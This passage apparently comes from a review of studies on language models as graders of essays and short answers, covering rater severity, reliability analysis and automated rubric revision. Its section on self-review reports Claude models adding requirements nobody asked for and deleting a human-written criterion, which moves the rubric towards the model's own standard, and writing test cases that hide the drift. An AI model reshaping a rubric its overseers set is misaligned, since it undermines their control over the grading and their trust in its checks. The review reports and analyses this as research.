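Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found a clear interaction of this kind in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, using the same rubric as academics had. They compared average marks on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of fitting a Rasch model, but the logic is the same. The models' overall averages were within about seven marks of the academics'. On single criteria, the models'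 averages ranged from 16.1 marks above the academics' for content to 8 below for presentation, though these two extremes come from different ways of prompting GPT-4o.

The overall mark is a weighted average of the seven criteria, so it hid much of this. A department that checked only final marks might have thought the models were nearly ready to use. But each essay had only one human marker, so the study can't show whether a second academic would have agreed with the first on content and presentation.

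Interpretive criteria seem to produce larger differences. In Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025), *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, 187 science teachers watched three classroom videos and commented on the pupils' ideas and on how the teacher in the video responded. Three people, GPT-4 and an older machine-learning system scored each comment 0 or 1. In a Rasch analysis, the variance in severity between raters was 0.249 for the comments on pupils' ideas and 6.343 for the comments on the teacher's responses. For the latter, a difference of one standard deviation (2.5) in severity changes the odds of a 1 by a factor of about 12. GPT-4 was the most lenient rater on both tasks, by a much wider margin on the second.

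With five raters, one unusual rater can account for most of that variance. The researchers also analysed the tasks separately, so the two figures aren't on exactly the same scale. Still, a 25-fold increase is hard to dismiss and fits the idea that raters rely more on their own standards when a criterion is loosely defined.

A Rasch analysis can also show which work remains hard to mark after adjusting for raters' severity. Cong and colleagues fitted one analysis to human marks for 1,600 news summaries and another to marks from 17 small open-weight models. For each summary and criterion, they measured the average gap between the marks and the analysis's predictions. On consistency, meaning whether a summary matches the facts of the article, the gap was above the models' median for 74.7% of summaries, compared with 50.8% for the human raters. On coherence, the figures were 34.8% for the models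 and 57.3% for the human raters.

Expert raters and the larger models in Cong and colleagues' study agreed fairly well about the quality of summaries (a rank correlation of 0.69), but even they barely agreed about which cases were hard (0.09). A teacher who sends only the borderline scripts to a person therefore can't assume that the scripts she finds difficult are the ones the model grades wrongly.

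### Reliability and generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, another tool from educational measurement, splits the variation in marks into its sources. Some comes from real differences between students, and the rest from things like which task a student got, which rater marked it, and how that rater reacted to that student. Researchers estimate how much each source contributes, then calculate how reliable the marks would be with more tasks or more raters.

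With $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ raters, the generalizability coefficient is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_{pt}/n_t + \sigma^2_{pr}/n_r + \sigma^2_{ptr}/(n_t n_r)}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance between students, $\sigma^2_{pt}$ is the variance from students doing better on some tasks than others, $\sigma^2_{pr}$ is the variance from raters ranking students differently, and $\sigma^2_{ptr}$ is the remaining variance. A coefficient of 1 means that the students would rank in the same order with another set of tasks and raters.

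Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied this to AP Chinese, an American exam that can earn students college credit. Thirty students each wrote two stories and two email replies. Two trained human raters and seven models scored every piece from 0 to 6, and the models' prompts included the rubric and scored examples. The table gives the variances for the stories.

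| Source | Human raters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.286 | 0.345 |
| Student and task | 0.093 | 0.130 |
| Student and rater | 0.059 | 0.094 |
| Remainder | 0.068 | 0.311 |

With two stories and two raters, the human coefficient is 0.286 / (0.286 + 0.047 + 0.030 + 0.017), or about 0.75. The coefficient for the models is lower, about 0.65, mostly because their remainder is large. Across both kinds of writing, with two tasks of each kind and two raters, the coefficients were 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for models.

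Like a correlation, the coefficient does not account for severity. On the stories, the two human raters differed more in severity than the models did, with a variance of 0.091 compared with 0.036. The humans' marks were still more reliable because the two raters ranked the students more similarly.

These results are probably weak evidence about current models, since all seven models tested are now several generations old. They ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1, so two "model raters" could differ greatly in ability. Each model marked each piece only once, so the remainder mixes random variation with repeatable disagreements about particular pieces of writing, and only repeated marking can separate the two.

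### An audit of twelve models

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), an audit of twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, did repeat the marking. All twelve models marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 American school essays. Each model marked every essay three times with the same rubric prompt and returned only scores. Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data.

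On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the models' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human reference (Llama 3.3) to 189 below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6), a spread of 219 points. Their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick had the same correlation as Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.53, but its marks averaged 40 points below the human reference. Two trained people marked each of the American essays, and they differed in severity by 1% of the scale or less, while the models differed by 15% to 33%. The models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's after adjusting for the wider range expected from eleven raters than from two.

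The table divides up the variation in the models' total marks for the Brazilian essays.

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same question | 56.7% |
| Differences in the models' general severity | 16.7% |
| Models disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| The same model changing its mark between runs | 7.8% |
| Differences between questions | 3.5% |
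| Models being more severe on some questions | 1.0% |

Random variation is the smallest of the three main kinds of disagreement. For every model, at least 38% of it came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. One or two runs were enough for a model to reproduce its own marks reliably. Averaging more runs makes a mark steadier but no closer to the human one. On three of the four sets of American essays, even the most accurate model differed more from a human marker than a second human marker did.

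Paraphrasing the rubric changed the models' order by severity, slightly for the Portuguese rubric (Kendall's tau of 0.89) and considerably for the English one (0.56). Asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones also shifted some models' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks. Severity therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a correction that works for one rubric may fail for another.

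Average marks also depend on the version of the model. On the Brazilian essays, they rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. The other three version changes that Sunkavalli tested moved the average by +125, −71 and −19, all more than chance would explain. Kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis that such shifts would leave it unchanged. A university that keeps its prompt but upgrades its model could usually detect four of the five shifts by marking the same 20 essays with both versions. Detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays.

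Sunkavalli also tested the models for halo, the tendency for a rater's overall impression of an essay to influence the marks on every criterion. If a rater's marks for grammar and argument are both higher than the Rasch analysis predicts for the same essays, the differences between actual and predicted marks will be correlated. The average correlation was 0.26 for the models on the Brazilian essays and 0.15 for human raters on American ones. This narrowly met the preregistered test for excessive halo, but the two groups had marked different essays on different criteria. When the models marked the same American essays on the same criteria as the human raters, their median correlation was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other. The human raters' correlations were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli regards the question as open, partly because the second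 comparison was not preregistered. Asking for each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the models' halo.

Calibration can correct a model's average severity but not its disagreements with human markers about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human marks but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. After Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to shift the model's marks, this fell to 10%, but another 16% now passed on the model's marks and failed on the human ones. The human marks for the Brazilian essays came from unnamed markers on practice websites, so the models' distance from them isn't necessarily error, but the differences between the models don't depend on those marks.

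### Whether models are too harsh or too generous

The direction of the models' errors differs across these studies. In the audit, eleven of the twelve models marked the Brazilian essays below the human reference, and every model that marked the American essays gave lower marks than the trained raters on all four sets. The models in the AP Chinese study also tended to give lower marks than people. In contrast, GPT-4 was the most lenient rater of the teachers' comments, and the models in the bioscience study mostly over-marked.

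The mix of weak and strong work may be part of the explanation. Models compressed marks on both the British psychology assignments and the bioscience essays, and a model that does this will look harsher on a sample with more strong essays. On the American essays, however, Sunkavalli found clear compression in only two of the four sets, none in the third, and the reverse in the fourth. That test grouped essays by one human rater's marks and compared the models' marks with the other rater's, so that one rater's random errors couldn't create the pattern.

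Whether a model marks above or below humans can also depend on how it receives the work. When Kay and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 each essay separately with the rubric, its overall marks averaged 3.6 below the academics'. When they submitted the same essays one after another in a single chat, with the same opening prompt, its marks averaged 7.3 above. GPT-4o went from 1.2 above to 7.1 above. They speculate that the models' marking drifted upwards during the long chat, but they didn't analyse the marks in the order they were given. Adding human marks to the chat, with or without written feedback, reduced the over-marking but didn't eliminate it.

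Language models are therefore unlikely to be harsh or generous markers in general. Even with one model and one rubric, whether the marking is harsh or generous can change with the setup.

### Whether a model could replace one marker

Some departments may care less about why a model differs from their markers than about whether it could replace one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three human markers and 50 to 100 pieces of work. It resembles the third-grader test from the computing exams but considers each marker separately.

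The test leaves out one marker at a time. For each answer, it compares the model's mark and the excluded marker's mark with those of the remaining markers. Let $p_M$ be the share of answers on which the model is at least as close to the others as the excluded marker is, and let $p_H$ be the share on which the excluded marker is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that marker if the data show convincingly that

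$$p_M > p_H - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper. The model passes if it beats at least half of the markers, after a correction for running several tests at once.

The disputed answer from the Thai bar exam illustrates the comparison and one of its weaknesses. The table compares each examiner with a model that gave the answer a mark of 5.5. Each distance is the root mean squared difference between the examiner's or model's mark and those of the two remaining examiners.

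| Excluded examiner | Examiner's distance | Model's distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, who gave 1 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| B, who gave 7 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| C, who gave 8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

The model is closer than the examiner in every row. This test, like a comparison with the average mark, can therefore favour a compromise mark that matches neither reading of the rubric. The test also counts only how often the model is closer, so a few very inaccurate marks would hardly affect the result.

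Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of them. Adding marked examples to the prompt generally helped, but asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't bring a similar benefit.

Their test requires the same people to mark all the work, which rarely happens in a large course where assistants divide the scripts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure repeatedly draws at least three human marks for each piece of work, replaces one with the model's mark, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. By default it tolerates a 10% increase in disagreement. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 35.3% of model-dataset pairs passed with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and 47.3% passed with the best of five prompting techniques for each pair. Better prompting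 evidently helps, but whether a model passed depended mainly on the task.

Passing the test supports using the model in place of a typical marker from the group on this kind of work. A model can pass even if its marks don't reflect how a minority of markers read the rubric, and Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group of markers when those differences matter.

### Models that agree with one another more than with people

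If several unrelated models make the same mistakes, the cause may be something they share, most obviously the prompt. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for shared mistakes in nine collections of human-marked work, seven of which used ordered levels, such as 1 to 5. The first set of judges was cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, plus Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted mark and writes no text. Every judge received the same description of each criterion, without examples.

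On all seven collections with ordered levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human marks. This is limited evidence that the judges read the rubrics differently from people, because even perfect judges would show the same pattern if the human marks contained a lot of random error. On four of the six collections where Rao and Callison-Burch could make the comparison, the judges agreed with the human marks at least as well as one human rater did with the others.

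The most striking exception is the ELLIPSE collection of essays by learners of English. The average kappa between the judges and the human marks was 0.18, compared with 0.50 for a human rater. People gave one of the top two levels, 4 or 5, in 36.3% of cases, while no judge in the first set (which counts Jev twice because it answered in two formats) did so in more than 4.2%.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed marking conventions that the criterion descriptions left out. ELLIPSE's scale describes the grammar of a level 5 essay as native-like. A trained rater may know that an essay with a few slips can still earn a 5, while a judge with only the description takes "native-like" literally. Missing conventions could also explain why the judges gave lower average marks than people on six of the seven collections. But Rao and Callison-Burch identified the candidate conventions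 by studying the judges' errors, so the fit between the conventions and the errors is not an independent test of the explanation.

The same marks could have other explanations. The models may have learned similar habits from overlapping training data. They may avoid top marks whatever the rubric says, or read every text too literally. Rounding also contributes, because nearly half of the human marks in ELLIPSE were averages halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up.

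A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, doesn't fit the missing-convention account well. It received the same descriptions as the other judges, so it should also have missed anything essential they lacked. Yet in one format its marks matched the human ones exactly 51.0% of the time, close to a human rater's 51.4%, while the other judges' rates were between 13% and 30%. In its other format, the Decider gave 10.7% of its marks in the top two levels, far fewer than people did but more than any judge in the first set.

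It may have learned suitable conventions in training, much as the fine-tuned models did on the computing exams. Its developers trained it on a large amount of labelled data, including human ratings from another of the seven collections. Rao and Callison-Burch don't know whether this helped with the essays, and they do not explain the result.

Every judge worked from one fixed description of each criterion, so the marks can't show whether the prompt lacked a rule or the model was unable to apply it. Either would produce the same interaction between grader and criterion. The same difficulty arises with the skipped steps in the proof study, the criterion-level gaps in the bioscience study, and the severity differences in the audit.

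Rao and Callison-Burch propose experiments that could separate some of these causes. One is to give the descriptions to people who have never trained as raters. If they also avoid the top two levels, the descriptions probably leave out something the trained raters knew. If they use those levels as freely as the trained raters did, the problem is more likely in the models. Another is to give the models the instructions the original raters used, or an example essay for each level, and see whether they give higher marks.

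## Studies that rewrite the prompt from marked disagreements

Another way to find out whether a prompt lacks something is to rewrite it and have the model grade again. Several research groups have automated this. They collect answers that a model and people graded differently, revise the prompt to remove those differences, and test the new prompt on answers not used in the revision. If the model and people also disagree less on these answers, the old wording caused some of the disagreement.

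A failed revision is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may be unable to apply the rule or nobody may have found the right sentence. Even a successful revision doesn't prove that the old prompt lacked a rule, since a new sentence can help by stating an existing rule more plainly.

### The common procedure

The methods differ in detail, but most follow these steps.

1. People mark a sample of answers, and the researchers split it into training, validation and test answers.
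2. The model marks a batch of training answers with the current prompt and gives a reason for each mark.
3. The software collects the answers where the model's mark differs from the human one.
4. A second call to a model reads these answers, with both marks and the reasons, and suggests what in the wording led to the errors.
5. A third call edits the rubric text.
6. The model marks the validation answers with the new text. The edit stays only if agreement with the human marks improves.
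7. After several rounds, the researchers measure agreement on the test answers.

The last step matters because an edit can improve agreement on the validation answers by luck. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, used a variant in which the software revises general advice on writing rubrics, and a model then writes a rubric from that advice. In 30 runs on ten short-answer questions, the software accepted a revision only if it raised the validation kappa, but two runs ended with a lower kappa on the test answers than they started with.

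### Learning from errors and asking about them

Chu, Shomer and colleagues (2024) present GradeOpt, an early system of this kind, in *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization*. GradeOpt adds a list of "adaptation rules" below the experts' question and rubric, which it leaves unchanged because even a small change could distort what the experts meant.

In one question, schoolteachers comment on a student's work about the heights of objects and the lengths of their shadows. One teacher wrote that the proportions were equal because the time and the angle of the sun were the same. The experts gave this answer 2, the top mark, but GPT-4o gave it 1, partly because the teacher hadn't cited the student's work. GradeOpt then added a rule that an answer explaining equal proportions and the conditions for them earns 2 even if it doesn't cite the student's work.

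The main test used eight questions with 229 to 265 answers each. GradeOpt used 70% of the answers to find errors, 10% to choose between versions and 20% for the final test. Average unweighted kappa, which treats all disagreements as equally serious, rose from 0.43 with the experts' rubric alone to 0.68 with the added rules. The test sets were small, so the rise in accuracy on the first question, from 85% to 92%, amounts to about four more correct marks out of 52.

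The rules helped less with answers from other teachers. Chu and colleagues collected more than 1,300 new answers to each of two questions. On the first question, the rules had raised kappa by 0.12 in the original test but by only 0.03 on the new answers, from 0.49 to 0.52. On the second, the gain fell from 0.29 to 0.11. Some of the rules evidently fitted the first sample of answers more than the question. Revising the rules for the first question with another 100 marked answers raised kappa to 0.64.

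An expert's mark shows that the model was wrong, but not why the expert disagreed. To find out, GradeOpt's successor, GradeHITL (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*), uses a model to write questions about unclear terms in the rubric or about how fully an answer meets a criterion. A grading expert answers the questions that arose from the model's least confident marks, and another model answers many of the rest. The software discards exchanges that don't lead to correct marks, and learns which of the others are worth showing to the model that diagnoses errors.

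On six of the teacher questions, GradeHITL had an average kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for GradeOpt. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 percentage points, or only about one more correct mark per question. When the software chose exchanges at random, kappa was 0.63, so much of the gain came from selecting useful exchanges. Li and colleagues didn't compare GradeHITL with a version in which a model answered every question, so it isn't clear how much the expert contributed. Asking an expert is still appealing, because an expert can state in one sentence a convention that might take dozens of marks to infer.

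### Fixing one type of error at a time

GradeOpt diagnoses a mixed batch of errors. If the batch includes some answers the model marked too harshly and others it marked too generously, the diagnosis may lead to a vague rule that fixes neither problem. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, avoid this with a system called CARO. It sorts the errors into a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each human mark coincided with each model mark. It then writes separate rules for the most common errors, such as giving a 1 to answers that people gave a 2.

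In one of their examples, about partial understanding, primary school pupils explained how a falcon sees a pigeon. A full answer has four steps: light travels to the pigeon, reflects off it and enters the falcon's eyes, and the brain processes the image. An answer with one or two steps earns 2 out of 4, and one with no accurate steps earns at most 1. Human graders gave 24 answers a score of 2, but the model gave them a score of 1 because it penalised the missing steps instead of crediting those that were there.

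CARO added a rule that one correct step is enough for a 2, which reduced these errors from 24 to 4. But the model then gave a 2 to nine answers that deserved a 1. A second rule said that vague statements about "seeing" don't count as a step, and this cut the new errors to five without bringing back the old ones. Kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.55 over the whole process.

The researchers blame the original rubric for giving too little guidance on partial understanding, but by their own description, the scale already awarded a 2 for one or two steps. The first rule may therefore have worked by telling the model more directly to look for what was right. The second rule added new guidance by specifying what counts as a step.

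CARO raised GPT-4o-mini's average kappa across three collections of answers from 0.22 to 0.56, while GradeOpt reached 0.47. In 93% of cases, the best final prompt came from a rule for a single type of error rather than from a version that merged several rules.

Accuracy can rise without any better reading of the rubric. On one physics criterion, where nearly all students deserved the same verdict, CARO's accuracy was 90% and GradeOpt's was 27%, but CARO's kappa was −0.02, which is no better than chance. The new rules apparently did little more than make the model give the most common verdict.

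### Predicting what an edit will fix and break

An edit that corrects ten marks and spoils nine looks almost useless if a researcher sees only the change in accuracy. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICWORLD*, count the two effects separately. They treat a mark as a series of decisions about whether the answer deserves more than 1, more than 2, and so on. At each boundary, an edit has a correction rate and a degradation rate:

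$$C = \frac{\text{wrong decisions that become right}}{\text{all decisions wrong before the edit}}, \qquad D = \frac{\text{right decisions that become wrong}}{\text{all decisions right before the edit}}.$$

If an edit corrects 6 of 20 wrong decisions and spoils 2 of 80 right ones, $C$ is 0.30 and $D$ is 0.025.

RubricWorld trains a small statistical model to predict both rates for a proposed edit. In each round it considers five edits and tests only the most promising one on marked answers. The prediction also depends on the current rubric, because earlier edits can change the effect of a later one. In an example with school essays, the same edit raised accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6% after one earlier edit but lowered it from 28.6% to 25.4% after another. A prompt writer who tests each sentence separately can't assume that the sentences will work together.

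The system accepts an edit only if fresh marked answers give statistical evidence that the edit corrects at least 80% of the errors it targets and spoils at most 8% of the correct decisions. At 95% confidence for each requirement, even an edit that corrected every error and spoiled no correct decisions would have to be tested on at least 14 wrong decisions and 36 correct ones. Few edits seem likely to pass, since those the system selected for testing corrected an average of only 16.2% of the errors they targeted.

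The largest gains were on the ASAP 2.0 school essays, where RubricWorld raised the quadratic weighted kappa of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini from 0.14 to 0.45, while the best competing method reached 0.21. But the starting point was very low. Kucia and colleagues had reached 0.60 on essays from the same collection with an older open-weight model and the full human rubric, without any revision. On short answers from teachers, GradeOpt did slightly better than RubricWorld with gpt-5-mini.

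### Starting from almost no rubric

In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested whether the starting rubric matters much when models can learn the human standard from marked essays. They started with either the detailed rubric that the human raters had, a simplified version of it, or a single sentence that only gave the scale. Models revised each rubric using 100 marked training essays and 100 validation essays. The table gives quadratic weighted kappas on test essays from ASAP, an older collection of American school essays, and from TOEFL11, a collection of essays by learners of English.

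| Starting rubric | ASAP, unrevised | ASAP, revised | TOEFL11, unrevised | TOEFL11, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One sentence | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After revision, the one-sentence rubric did better than the unrevised, detailed human rubric on both collections. The revised rubrics contained explicit rules of the form "if the essay has this feature, give this score". But the comparison is uneven, because only the revised rubrics drew on 200 marked essays. When both starting rubrics were revised using those essays, the difference on ASAP was only 0.02. The study therefore shows that marked essays can replace much of a written rubric, but not that the human rubric was badly written. Revision improved four of the five models tested on ASAP, but only two on TOEFL11.

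### How many marks these methods need

The table below is a guide to how much human marking these methods need. It doesn't rank the studies, because they use different tasks, models and kinds of kappa. The second column counts the marked answers or essays available for revising and choosing the rubric, excluding those used for the final test.

| Method | Marked pieces per task | Kappa before | Kappa after |
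|---|---|---|---|
| GradeOpt | 180–210 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| GradeHITL | about 180 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| CARO | 160–350 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Reflect-and-revise, detailed rubric, ASAP | 200 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Learned advice on writing rubrics | 1,000–1,400 | 0.55 | 0.57–0.62 |
| RubricWorld, ASAP 2.0 | about 2,050 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The first three rows report unweighted kappas, and the rest report quadratic weighted kappas. In every row, the "before" figure comes from the experts' unrevised rubric or the unrevised original prompt. Most of RubricWorld's marks are for its acceptance tests.

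Around 200 marked answers per question is far more than most teachers have before they start marking, though a large course or an examination board could provide them. Sunkavalli found that adjusting a model's marks achieves most of its possible improvement with 30 to 100 marked essays, but this doesn't teach the model any conventions. The other alternative is fine-tuning, for which Habibullah and colleagues used about 3,900 marked answers from two exams. A revised prompt has the advantage that a teacher can read the new rules and delete any she disagrees with.

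### The rubric or the habits of its raters

These methods favour any wording that brings the model's scores closer to the human marks. Harada and colleagues describe those marks to the model as the "desired" scores and ask for a rubric that will help to match them. The revised rubric may recover a convention the raters share, such as forgiving skipped steps because everyone on the course does, but it may also recover a bias they haven't noticed, such as favouring long essays. Testing the rubric on held-out work can't distinguish the convention from the bias if the same people marked that work.

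The rubric asks for a clear and explicit analysis of the proportional relationship. GradeOpt's rule about shadows may reflect a view all the experts share, that such an analysis doesn't require evidence from the student's work. Or the experts may have been generous to one answer, and the software made a general rule from that one case.

A second group of graders could help answer this question. They would learn the same rubric separately from the first group and mark the held-out answers without seeing the first group's marks or the revised prompt. The researchers would then compare each group's marks with the model's marks from before and after the revision. The kappas below are invented.

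| Prompt | Agreement with first group | Agreement with second group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Revised, capturing a shared reading | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Revised, capturing the first group's habits | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The comparison works only if the two groups agree reasonably well with each other.

If the second group comes from the same department, it will share the department's conventions, so it can show whether a rule is one person's habit or the department's. Graders from elsewhere can show whether the rule is also followed outside the department. A department may well want its own conventions in the prompt, but they may not suit others. On the British assignments, Corsi and colleagues found that the best prompts at one university often did badly at another.

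These studies tested revised rubrics on new answers, but none set out to test them on a second group of graders. They therefore provide much stronger evidence that revision can reproduce a particular group's marks than that it recovers the meaning of a rubric.

### Revision without human marks

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that asking a model to check a good rubric for gaps and ambiguities, without giving it any marked work, can ruin the rubric. They wrote security reports on 12 invented computer systems. Some reports were correct and others had a planted flaw, so the researchers knew which ones should pass. The rubric was a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a report had to meet all of them. Claude models graded the reports and revised the rubric.

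A hand-written rubric initially passed 97% of the 36 correct reports. After four rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 without human labels, it passed only 6%. Opus had added requirements that weren't part of the task, most often a recommended fix for each problem. In a second run, the share fell to 11%.

When a report must meet every criterion to pass, such additions can fail many correct reports. If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, no single criterion would look unreasonable, but with independent errors only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of correct reports will pass.

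Another rubric became too lenient after self-review. The researchers had improved it using 36 labelled reports, and it included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. With this question, the rubric caught all 12 reports that left out a weakness the rubric's author hadn't anticipated. During self-review, Opus deleted the question from nearly every system's rubric, once calling it "vague", and the catch rate fell to 25% in one run and 8% in another. Claude Sonnet kept the question but turned it into a list of expected weaknesses, which had much the same effect.

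In both cases, the reviser moved the rubric towards its own standard for a good report. The model's own test cases didn't reveal the problem. To repair a rubric that passed only 6% of correct reports, a model wrote 72 test reports with expected verdicts, and the grader's verdicts matched at least 71 of them in every round. The rubric still passed 6% of the real correct reports, because the model had written the test reports to the same mistaken standard.

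The drift also appeared in a set of AI answers that human annotators had checked against source documents. There, 48 labelled examples raised the pass rate for faithful answers from 43% to 71%, and one round of self-review brought it back down to 46%.

### Why flawed test work hides the problem

Researchers often build a test set by planting errors, so most of the work in it is flawed. A rubric that fails almost everything can look excellent on such a set. The rubric that passed 5.6% of correct reports caught 98.6% of flawed ones. On a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, its accuracy is

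$$0.9 \times 0.986 + 0.1 \times 0.056 \approx 0.89.$$

The hand-written rubric passed 97.2% of correct reports and caught 83.3% of flawed ones, for an accuracy of only about 85% on the same set, so the nearly useless rubric would score higher. On a set with equal numbers of correct and flawed reports, the hand-written rubric would score 90% and the nearly useless one 52%, about the same as guessing.

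A teacher could make the same mistake by testing her prompt only on scripts with known errors, which would show how well it catches errors but hardly anything about how it grades good work. Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of correct work passed and the share of flawed work caught, instead of accuracy.

### Checking each change to a rubric

The two rates show that a rubric has got worse, but not which criterion is responsible. Asgari and colleagues identify it with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The criteria are added to an empty rubric in random order, and the first one that a report fails changes its verdict from pass to fail. If the report fails $n$ criteria, each is equally likely to come first, so each gets a share of $1/n$. The share counts as credit if the report was flawed and as blame if it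 was correct.

| Report | Correct verdict | Criteria it fails | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | A | A: 1 credit |
| 2 | Fail | A, B | ½ credit each |
| 3 | Fail | B, C, D | ⅓ credit each |
| 4 | Pass | D | D: 1 blame |
| 5 | Pass | None | None |

Criterion A has to stay, because no other criterion catches report 1. Deleting D would let the correct report 4 pass, and B and C would still catch report 3. Either B or C could go too, but the shares have to be recalculated after each deletion. In the self-review experiments, the models deleted 186 criteria, of which 78 had caught a flawed report that no other criterion caught and only two had wrongly failed a correct one.

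The researchers then tested four checks on proposed revisions:

- **Regression test:** reject the revision if verdicts on a set of labelled reports get noticeably worse.
- **Protection by origin:** don't let a model delete or rewrite criteria that came from people or from human labels, and block new ones that fail more than half of all reports.
- **Shapley check:** block a deletion if the criterion is the only one to catch some flawed report, and block an addition if it fails any correct one.
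- **Combined check:** apply both protection by origin and the Shapley check.

Each of the first three checks let a harmful change through. The regression test accepted a revision that changed no verdict on its labelled reports but, on other systems, cut the share of correct reports that passed from 96% to 71%. Protection by origin let through new criteria that wrongly failed only a minority of reports. The Shapley check allowed the open question about other weaknesses to be deleted, because each system had only one labelled report that could show the question's value, and the test held that report back. The combined check kept the rubric within five percentage points of its starting quality in nine of ten runs. It also preserved the gains on the answers checked against source documents, but on a set of conversation summaries it recovered only about half of the loss from self-review.

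A simpler safeguard is to let the model delete or merge criteria but not add any. This did no harm on the security reports, but it lowered the pass rate for correct summaries from 78% to 71%.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that strictness comes mainly from the rubric, because changing the model moved the pass rate by only a few points. That seems at odds with Sunkavalli, who found large differences in severity between models using the same rubric. All the graders in the security experiment were Claude models, and specific yes-or-no questions leave little room for a model to apply its own standard. When the same models graded on a general 1-to-5 scale, with a 5 needed to pass, the share of correct reports they passed ranged from 12.5% to 79%.

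Most school rubrics add up points, so an unwanted criterion would usually lower a student's score by a mark or two instead of failing the whole answer. When the researchers allowed a report to miss one criterion, one of the overly strict rubrics passed 69% of correct reports instead of 6%. The drift would therefore affect each student's mark less, but a teacher might also take longer to notice it.
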